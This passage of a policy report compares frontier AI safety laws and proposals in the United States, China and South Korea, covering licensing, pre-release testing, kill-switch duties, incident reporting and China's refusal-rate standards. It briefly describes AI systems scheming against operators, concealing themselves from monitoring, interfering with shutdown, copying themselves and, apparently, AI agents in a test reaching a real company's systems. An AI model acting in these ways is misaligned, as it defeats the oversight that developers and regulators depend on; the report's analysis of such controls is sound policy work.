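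The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licences, and its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules. The framework sets no compute threshold or fines and does not specify a penalty for releasing a model without a licence. The oversight body and private citizens could take companies to court over harms such as breaches of privacy. The examples given for "safety brakes" concern automated decisions about people, rather than a shutdown capability like the one in SB 1047. A bank that used AI to reject loan applications would have to tell the applicants and let them request a human review.

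Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The testing bill that he and Hawley introduced two years later does not require a licence.

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 without going through Congress. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government on the training, their protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It did not require companies to meet a safety standard or wait for approval. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* notes that President Donald Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office in 2025. This ended the reporting requirement.

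### Federal review before release in the 2024 bill

In December 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan turned their earlier framework into a bill, S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), according to Office of Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. It covers only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and has no provisions on a model escaping its developer's control. It applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, that people in the United States can use, and that are either general-purpose or specialised in a dangerous field such as biology.

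A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce would be in charge. Developers would have to:

1. follow the office's standards for red-teaming and other ways of reducing these risks during development;
2. follow federal cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights;
3. run an evaluation of the office's design before deploying a model, and send the office the results.

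The bill would also require cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips to collect information about foreign customers, including who ultimately owns them. Owners of the largest data centres would have to report where the centres are.

Officials would write the evaluation and interpret the results, but the developer would run it. As a baseline, officials would use a person's ability to create one of these threats without any covered frontier model. So a developer could not defend a new model that helped people make nerve agents by showing that last year's frontier model helped them just as much.

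The office could review the results for up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks to national security. It would have to explain its decision. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and each could take another 90 days. A developer that tried both in turn might wait about nine months from its first notice.

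Under the bill, anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day. However, the bill does not expressly require a developer to wait for the review to finish before releasing a model. It leaves timelines to optional regulations, and without them a developer might be able to release a model the day after submitting its results.

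The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. AGORA's entry for the bill, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), lists it as defunct.

### Compulsory testing by the Department of Energy

In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require the Department of Energy to create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and would require developers to take part.

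The duty would fall on anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill sets no revenue threshold, so a small company that substantially modified a large downloadable model would have to take part. A developer would be covered as soon as it started a training run. The department could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

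On request, a developer would have to hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include:

- the system's code;
- its training data;
- its model weights;
- the software that runs it;
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

None of the state laws requires a developer to give its model's weights to the government. Testers could use the weights to fine-tune the model, but the department's copy would be another that spies could steal, and the bill has no specific rules for protecting it.

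The department would offer classified tests to estimate how likely a system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the system's designers or operators. The red teams would need expertise comparable to sophisticated attackers'. The programme would also arrange independent third-party assessments where feasible. Each participant would get a formal report on the risks the programme found.

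Some of the definitions are too broad to guide a test. Loss of control includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that answered in French when told to use English would count. The list of incidents also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, which testers could hardly measure in one model before release.

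The bill bans deployment, including the release of open weights, unless the developer is taking part in the programme and has provided what the department requested. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as forcing developers to submit models for testing before they reach the market. The bill requires somewhat less, because a developer can release a model that has not finished or passed the tests. It could lawfully release a model the day after receiving a report that the model helps terrorists.

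The bill would set a penalty of at least $1 million a day for a violation, with no stated maximum. A developer that refused to take part for a year would owe at least $365 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The bill would therefore punish a company much more harshly for withholding information than for releasing a dangerous model after cooperating fully.

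Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, including certification and licensing. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The bill defines artificial superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no action on the bill by June 2026 beyond its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee.

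### Objections to licences and government tests

Lawmakers who require a licence must decide who needs one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made this point about the 2023 framework, although CSET's director had told Congress that a new agency might be necessary to license AI software. The framework would have put GPT-4 and facial recognition under one regime, despite their very different risks. The later Senate bills largely avoid this problem by using a compute threshold.

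Another objection is that even a modest testing programme will grow into regulation. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on S. 2938, concedes that the bill gives the Department of Energy no regulatory powers over developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure with a penalty is still a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation. The sponsors answer in the bill's statement of purpose that Congress needs evidence from tests before deciding how to regulate. But the blogger's prediction is reasonable, since the bill orders the department to draft licensing proposals.

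Licensing can also protect established companies, which can pay for lawyers and withstand long delays more easily than newcomers can. The opening provisions of S. 5616 reflect this concern, calling for rules that do not bar new entrants or cause American companies to lose their lead over foreign adversaries. The bill covers only five risks and the largest models, and it sets a deadline for each review. These limits reduce costs more than delays, because nine months is a long time to wait while competitors release models.

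Government testers also need money and staff. S. 5616 would authorise $50 million for its office and let that office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. According to the blog post, S. 2938 provides no new funding, so the Department of Energy would have to pay for its expert red teams from its existing budget.

Supporters of government standards reply that the alternative is to trust the companies. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders, arguing that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits of models. This is a strong argument against the state laws, which allow weak protocols, but it gives less reason to think that a federal office would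 judge models well.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a wide-ranging draft, the Great American AI Act. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, three days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach.

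The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
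| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety protocol; have a yearly audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Retain a government-licensed verifier |

A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would count as a large developer under this bill but not in California or New York, which set higher revenue thresholds.

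The protocol resembles the one in the state laws, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for it. A developer whose protocol promised only one biology quiz might therefore break the law, depending on those requirements. The definition of a critical safety incident is also broader than in the state laws. It includes unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

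Unlike the 2023 framework, which would license developers, the bill would have the Under Secretary license verifiers. A verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This goes well beyond the compliance audit in Illinois. But weighing a model's benefits to medicine against a small chance of mass death is a political judgment as much as a technical one, and the very large developer would choose the verifier who made it.

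A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and most other violations up to $1 million.

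In return, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and verification, or incident reporting. The summary identifies SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" could lead to lawsuits over duties already in force. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, co-sponsor Rep. Scott Peters says uniform standards are better than a "fifty-state patchwork". The federal duties would be stricter than the state ones in several respects, but states that found them inadequate could not add to them. ARI and its allies asked Congress for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

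### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their shutdown bill on the same day, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others through a hosted service or similar means and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring these companies to be able to:

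- stop the system from running;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

SB 1047 would also have required the ability to stop training, which is not on this list. The department would also have to consider requiring gradual steps, such as slowing the system or disabling one capability, and weigh the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days.

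The department could order a shutdown or a milder step only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The bill defines four kinds of incident: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. A company could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on orders.

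It is unclear whether the department could have used this power after the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were taking part in a test and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The department could argue that the test ended when the attack on a real company began. The sponsors could remove the ambiguity by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

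According to Rep. Lieu's office, the bill as written also does not affect open-weight models. This avoids the dispute over open models that SB 1047 faced, but leaves those models outside the bill's safeguards.

### The Senate talks and other proposals

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent September 2026 negotiating a different bill. It would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that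 they were taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test their products. The bill would have combined SB 1047's reasonable care requirement with federal testing. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

Other members offered narrower measures or much stricter ones. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys them:

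- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for organisations that use AI agents.
- Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have the same institute lead a process for testing and verifying models, and would ban software for bypassing their safety controls.
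- The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would let people sue the developers and operators of agents over hacking incidents.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents, protect whistleblowers and undergo regular review by registered outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. The draft would also override some state laws. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from mistaken orders better than the FRONTIER Act's hearing does, but a court case may take too long to stop a dangerous model before it causes harm.

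### Prospects in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. These changes would meet much of ARI's demand on state laws but could lose some Republican support.

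The sponsors will probably need that support. Reuters reported in September that Trump considered existing powers adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and the Democrats are at least 11 votes short in the Senate.

### A dangerous model under the federal proposals

The bills differ in when they would let officials stop a very large developer from releasing the model in the earlier example, which helps beginners make a virus and has refusals that are easy to bypass. S. 5616 would give officials the clearest power to intervene, because the office could prohibit deployment solely because the model's results exceeded the baseline. Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy might discover the danger itself but could not block the release if the developer had cooperated. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop the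 model if the risk was imminent, but the developer could dispute that it was imminent while no known terrorist was trying to use the model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could intervene only after an incident.

| Safeguard | 2023 framework | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | FRONTIER Act (2026) | AI Kill Switch Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Risk management programme | None; federal standards apply | None | Yes, with federal minimum requirements | None |
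| Shutdown capability | None | None | None | None listed | Yes |
| Security of weights | None listed | Federal standards | None | Part of the protocol | None |
| Testing | Before deployment, as a licence condition | Developer runs a federal evaluation | Department of Energy tests | Developer assesses risks under its protocol | None |
| Outside checks | Audits by the oversight body | Commerce review of results | Third-party assessments where feasible | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest | Federal check that the company obeyed an order |
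| Incident reports | Yes | None | None | Yes | Within 15 days |
| Power to stop a model | Implied by the licence | Commerce, after a review | Only if the developer does not take part | Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | Homeland Security, after an incident |
| Main penalty | Not specified | Up to $1 million a day; prison for defying a ban | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order |

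## Safeguards listed in China's framework and standards

China has binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public, and providers of many such services must register them with the government. A national standard that supports registration sets exact pass rates for a model's training data and answers. Measures against severe risks, such as a way to stop a model that has escaped human control, appear mainly in a separate, voluntary framework.

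### Rules, standards and guidance

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment but does not provide a detailed test. SESEC, a project that places a European standards expert in China, describes TC260-003 as the standard for that assessment.

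In February 2024, TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, 2024). It then rewrote the document as a national standard. The draft was open for public comment until 22 July 2024, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). The final version is GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). Its drafters included state institutes, universities and companies such as Baidu, Huawei Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has signed the EU code.

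The "T" in "GB/T" means that a standard is recommended. Standards with only "GB" before the number are mandatory, such as GB 45438-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025).

TC260 released version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is neither a law nor a standard, on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. China's computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of version 2.0 under the regulator's guidance, according to the official announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares the framework's status to that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework.

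| Text | Who wrote or issued it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (July 2023) | Seven government bodies | Binding on services offered to the public |
| TC260-003 (February 2024) | TC260, with institutes, universities and companies | Technical document that supports registration |
| GB/T 45654-2025 (effective November 2025) | TC260 prepared it; two state agencies issued it | Recommended national standard that supports registration |
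| GB 45438-2025, on labels (effective September 2025) | The same two agencies issued it | Mandatory national standard |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 and 2.0 (September 2024 and 2025) | TC260, joined by the emergency response centre for version 2.0 | Guidance |

### How the framework pairs risks with countermeasures

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists risks in one chapter and technical countermeasures in the next, under matching headings. Some risks come from the technology itself, including its models, data and computer systems. Others come from how people use it, and the framework divides these into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The headings match only by category, so a few countermeasures often have to address several quite different risks.

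The match is closest for weapons. The framework includes the risk that AI will help people without expertise design, make or obtain missiles or nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Under the framework, developers should keep sensitive data on these subjects out of the training data. Providers should remove features that people might abuse and get better at tracing what customers use a system for. Keeping sensitive data out of training resembles the data filtering in the EU code's list of examples. The framework does not limit how much sensitive data may remain or name anyone to check.

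The framework has much less on the theft of model weights. Under the matching heading, it recommends that developers follow secure development standards from design to maintenance. A separate list of guidelines adds that they should secure the training environment, for instance with encryption. Neither passage specifies which attackers a developer should be able to withstand, and the framework does not call for a register of copies like the one in the EU code.

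The countermeasures that the framework lists under cyberattacks miss much of the risk. The framework describes criminals using AI to find software flaws, crack passwords and write malicious code. These countermeasures protect the model from tampering and control sensitive data in its outputs, but a criminal could still attack someone else using a model that no one has tampered with. The measures on tracing and on features that could be abused would help more, and the framework lists cyber weapons among the risks they address.

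Version 1.0 also classes loss of control as an ethical risk, in which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. The measures under the matching heading are checks for discrimination and, in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure, "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". An emergency control could well be an off switch, but the text does not specify one. The emergency measures apply to AI used in key sectors, which may not be the most capable AI, and the heading has no equivalent advice for a laboratory testing a powerful new model.

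The guidelines for particular groups contain some of the more practical advice on stopping a system. Developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a commercial product. Users in key sectors should keep AI under human control and be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident. This fallback would limit the disruption if a supplier suddenly had to shut down its model.

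TC260 also proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", and requiring them to have safety protection throughout their life cycle. This is the part of the framework closest to the compute thresholds in American and European law, but version 1.0 gives no figure, so a developer could not tell from it whether its next model would qualify.

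### Human control, weapons and open models in version 2.0

The second version covers extreme risks in more detail. A new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control as its first principle. Sheehan and Singer quote the official English wording, which calls for a system of human control at the critical stages, so that people keep "the final decision-making authority".

The framework suggests that developers guard against loss of control with "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" in "extreme situations". A circuit breaker would presumably stop a system automatically when it crossed a limit, while one-click control would let a person intervene at once. The two are useful together because an automatic limit may miss a new kind of failure and a person may react too slowly.

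These mechanisms are China's nearest counterpart to the shutdown duty in SB 1047, but the framework is not binding and lists them only as examples, after the words "such as". The quoted wording also does not specify who decides that a situation is extreme, how quickly the system has to stop, or whether every copy has to stop.

According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a "major leap" to make human control of the technology the core objective. Wang's commentary appeared on the regulator's website, which suggests that officials were at least comfortable with this reading but is weaker evidence that they planned to require anything.

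Version 2.0 describes a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Terrorists might get this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with military uses during training.

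The quoted countermeasure is again to exclude sensitive data from training, which TC260 had recommended in almost the same words a year earlier. It does not fit the new concern very well. A model that was not trained on a paper about nerve agents could still find the paper online and explain it to a user. Restricting what the model can look up, or checking its answers, would address that more directly.

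The framework also discusses open-weight models, which anyone can download and which Chinese companies release in large numbers. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. A flaw in a popular model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The framework proposes stronger assessment of how flaws spread between models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, with good reason, because it addresses only the first risk. A criminal who retrains a model to help with fraud is using its abilities, and the model may have no flaw for an assessor to find.

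Version 2.0 introduces five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where and how widely people use the system and how intelligent it is, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for this grading. If regulators attached duties to the top levels, they might require a circuit breaker for systems with an extremely serious risk but not for a shopping assistant. The framework leaves each sector's regulators to adopt and adapt the grades.

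### The numbers in TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025

Both versions of the standard for public AI services define safety in terms of the same 31 risks. Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern business misconduct such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

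The tests begin with training data. Before collecting from a source such as a website, the provider checks a random sample of it. The provider may not collect from that source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains one of the first 29 risks. The provider repeats the check on the data it collects, then filters all the data before training.

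The provider also has to prepare material for testing the model. The State Administration for Market Regulation recommends at least:

- 10,000 keywords for detecting risky content, updated every week;
- 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, to see whether the model's answers are safe;
- 500 questions that the model should refuse;
- 500 questions that it should not refuse.

The standard requires the provider to update the test questions at least once a month. The questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, and topics such as gender and health. Without these questions, a company could get a perfect safety score by making its model refuse to discuss politics. The model must answer everything except obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to get unlawful or harmful content.

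At least 90 per cent of the model's answers in the safety test must be free of all 31 risks, so 100 bad answers out of 1,000 would be acceptable. This is less lenient than it sounds, because the questions deliberately target the risks and the figure applies to the model's raw output. A separate filter might still catch many of the bad answers before a customer saw them.

TC260-003 (2024) sets sample sizes and pass rates as requirements in its main text. GB/T 45654-2025 barely changes the numbers, but it keeps only the 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent rate for safe answers in the main text. It moves the other pass rates and the sample sizes to an appendix of reference methods. A provider could therefore argue for a different way of testing refusals, although an official would probably expect a good reason for departing from the appendix.

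Some other requirements became looser. TC260-003 required providers to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers choose the number, as long as they tell users. It also omits the duty to assess the supply chain for chips and software. But it adds rules for models that run on a customer's own device, and it requires regular checks for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently.

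### A chatbot that fails by one question

Suppose a company tests a text chatbot under the methods in the 2025 appendix, using the smallest samples allowed.

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result | The company's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 3,850 acceptable (96.25%) | Pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all items | At least 98% acceptable | 98.4% acceptable | Pass |
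| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe | 907 safe (90.7%) | Pass |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe | 921 safe (92.1%) | Pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 284 refused (94.7%) | Fail |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 12 refused (4%) | Pass |

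The chatbot gave 284 refusals, one short of the 285 it needed. The appendix counts an item as compliant only if the provider achieves every expected result, so the item on the safety of the model's output is non-compliant, despite the good results for the chatbot's answers.

The company would do better to find out which 16 questions the model answered and train it on similar ones than to train it to refuse more in general. A more cautious model may also start refusing innocent questions, and it can refuse only three more of those before it fails the last test.

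A model near the threshold can also pass or fail by chance. If it refuses exactly 95 per cent of such questions in the long run, it will fail on about four in ten random samples of 300. The company writes the questions and draws the sample itself, and the standard does not forbid drawing another. A company whose model fails could therefore retest it unchanged and have a fair chance of passing. A regulator could prevent this by drawing the questions itself or by asking for the results of every attempt.

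TC260-003 would have required the company to report the failure, describe what it had already done, and explain how it planned to meet the requirement. The overall conclusion would have been that the company "partially" met the requirements. Neither version specifies whether the regulator must then refuse to register the service.

### How registration gives the standard force

Departing from a recommended standard is not in itself illegal. But a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, such as a general chatbot for the public, must deal with the regulator. According to its introduction, the 2025 standard is meant to support registration and testing. Officials can use it to judge a provider's application.

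In 2024, TC260 stated that providers were to carry out the assessment in TC260-003 when they registered, and submit the report. They could do the assessment themselves or hire an outside agency, so an independent audit was not compulsory. If they did it themselves, the report had to be signed by the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety assessment and for its legal review. The signatures make it harder for senior managers to claim later that they did not know about a bad result.

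TC260-003 also let a provider use a different measure if it could prove that the measure achieved the same safety effect. This resembles the EU code's rule on equivalent security safeguards, but under TC260-003 the provider still had to record that it did not conform to the provision and add an explanation. A company that used a substitute therefore could not report full compliance, which gave it a reason to adopt the listed measure even when its own was better.

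Under TC260-003, a provider that built its service on another company's model had to choose one that was already registered. This gave developers a commercial reason to register their models if they wanted Chinese businesses to build public services on them. The 2025 standard does not repeat the rule.

The pressure to comply is strongest at registration and may weaken afterwards. Providers have to repeat the assessment after important updates, but they organise it themselves, and a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks has an incentive to classify few of those updates as important. In May 2026, CSET published a translation of the same standard under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). In a note to the translation, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are,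 citing the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and the speed at which they release new models.

### Severe risks under the content tests

The 31 risks do not include helping someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or a model evading human control. An assessor might count instructions for a nerve agent as endangering national security or people's health, but the standard does not require any questions on the subject. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a related draft standard on training data, says in a translators' note that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm.

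A model can also pass despite a serious weakness in one area. Suppose the company has the minimum of 500 questions that its model should refuse, 20 of them on terrorism and extremism. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of these. If the model answered all 12 and refused everything else, its refusal rate would be 96 per cent and it would pass. An average is a reasonable measure for offensive remarks, which each do limited harm, but a poor one when a single answer could help someone kill many people. The standard could correct this by setting a separate, much stricter rate for the most dangerous subjects.

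TC260-003 mentioned severe risks in its general provisions, which told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that someone might use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test or pass rate to this advice. The 2025 standard omits the passage. TC260 may have considered the framework a better place for it, but the standard has more practical force than the framework and no longer covers these risks.

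The standard also applies only to services for the public. A company that uses a powerful model for its own research would not have to test it. A company that publishes a model's weights without running a service would probably be exempt too, even though version 2.0 of the framework identifies open models as a source of danger.

The unreleased model described earlier, which helps beginners make a virus and whose refusals testers can bypass within hours, could pass every test in the 2025 appendix. None of those tests measures how much a model improves a beginner's laboratory work, and an assessor following the appendix would have no reason to run such a trial. The framework advises developers to keep dangerous data out of training, but there is no penalty for ignoring that advice. The regulator might still object under its general powers if it learned of the danger, but nothing in the standard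 would prompt it to check.

China can turn advice into an obligation quickly. Version 1.0 of the framework recommended rules for labelling AI-generated content in September 2024, and the mandatory labelling standard took effect less than a year later. Sheehan and Singer expected China to convert the framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would convert its own. They also wrote in October 2025 that control of politically sensitive content had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and thought this unlikely to change. Labels serve that purpose well because they help the authorities trace what people read and share. A circuit breaker for an advanced model would need a different justification, although the Communist Party also has reasons to want one because it values control.

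## Requirements in South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, makes it a legal duty to reduce the risks of very large AI systems, whereas China leaves this to voluntary guidance. Under Japan's 2025 law, companies should cooperate with the government but face no penalties if they don't. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks.

### South Korea's safety duties

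The Korean Act has separate rules for generative AI, "high-impact" AI and very large systems. Companies must tell users when a product runs on generative AI and label the AI's output. AI is high-impact if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights in listed fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

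Article 32 covers the very large systems. It draws partly on California's SB 1047, according to Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. Sangchul Park is a law professor at Seoul National University and a member of the presidential council that has asked for changes to the Act. In his translation, the article requires a company to:

1. identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle;
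2. establish a risk management system that monitors and responds to AI-related safety accidents;
3. submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

Article 32 therefore requires developers to reduce risks, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to describe how they do so. A developer that released the virus-assisting model from the earlier example, whose refusals were easy to bypass, could hardly claim to have mitigated the risk. However, the article does not specify how far a company must reduce a risk or ban unsafe releases. It also does not mention outside evaluators, audits or the security of model weights. Companies must submit their results to the minister but do not have to publish a safety protocol.

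The ministry issued safety guidelines on the day the Act took effect. They explain how to decide whether a system is covered, assess and reduce foreseeable risks, escalate incidents within the company and report them to outside authorities, and submit the results, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI* (2026). The guidelines are only a reference aid. Park finds them rigorous but broad and ambiguous.

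Another South Korean guideline, on high-impact AI, contains the country's closest equivalent to SB 1047's shutdown duty. According to Park, developers are expected under this guideline to provide for human control, including error detection and "kill switch mechanisms". He objects that developers usually cannot intervene once a customer is running the system. The guidelines do not settle whether a general-purpose model counts as high-impact AI when, for example, a hospital builds a product on it.

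### Which systems the decree covers

Under the Act, the duty applies to systems trained with computing power at or above a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in California and New York, but adds two conditions. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and it must pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that a system must meet all three conditions.

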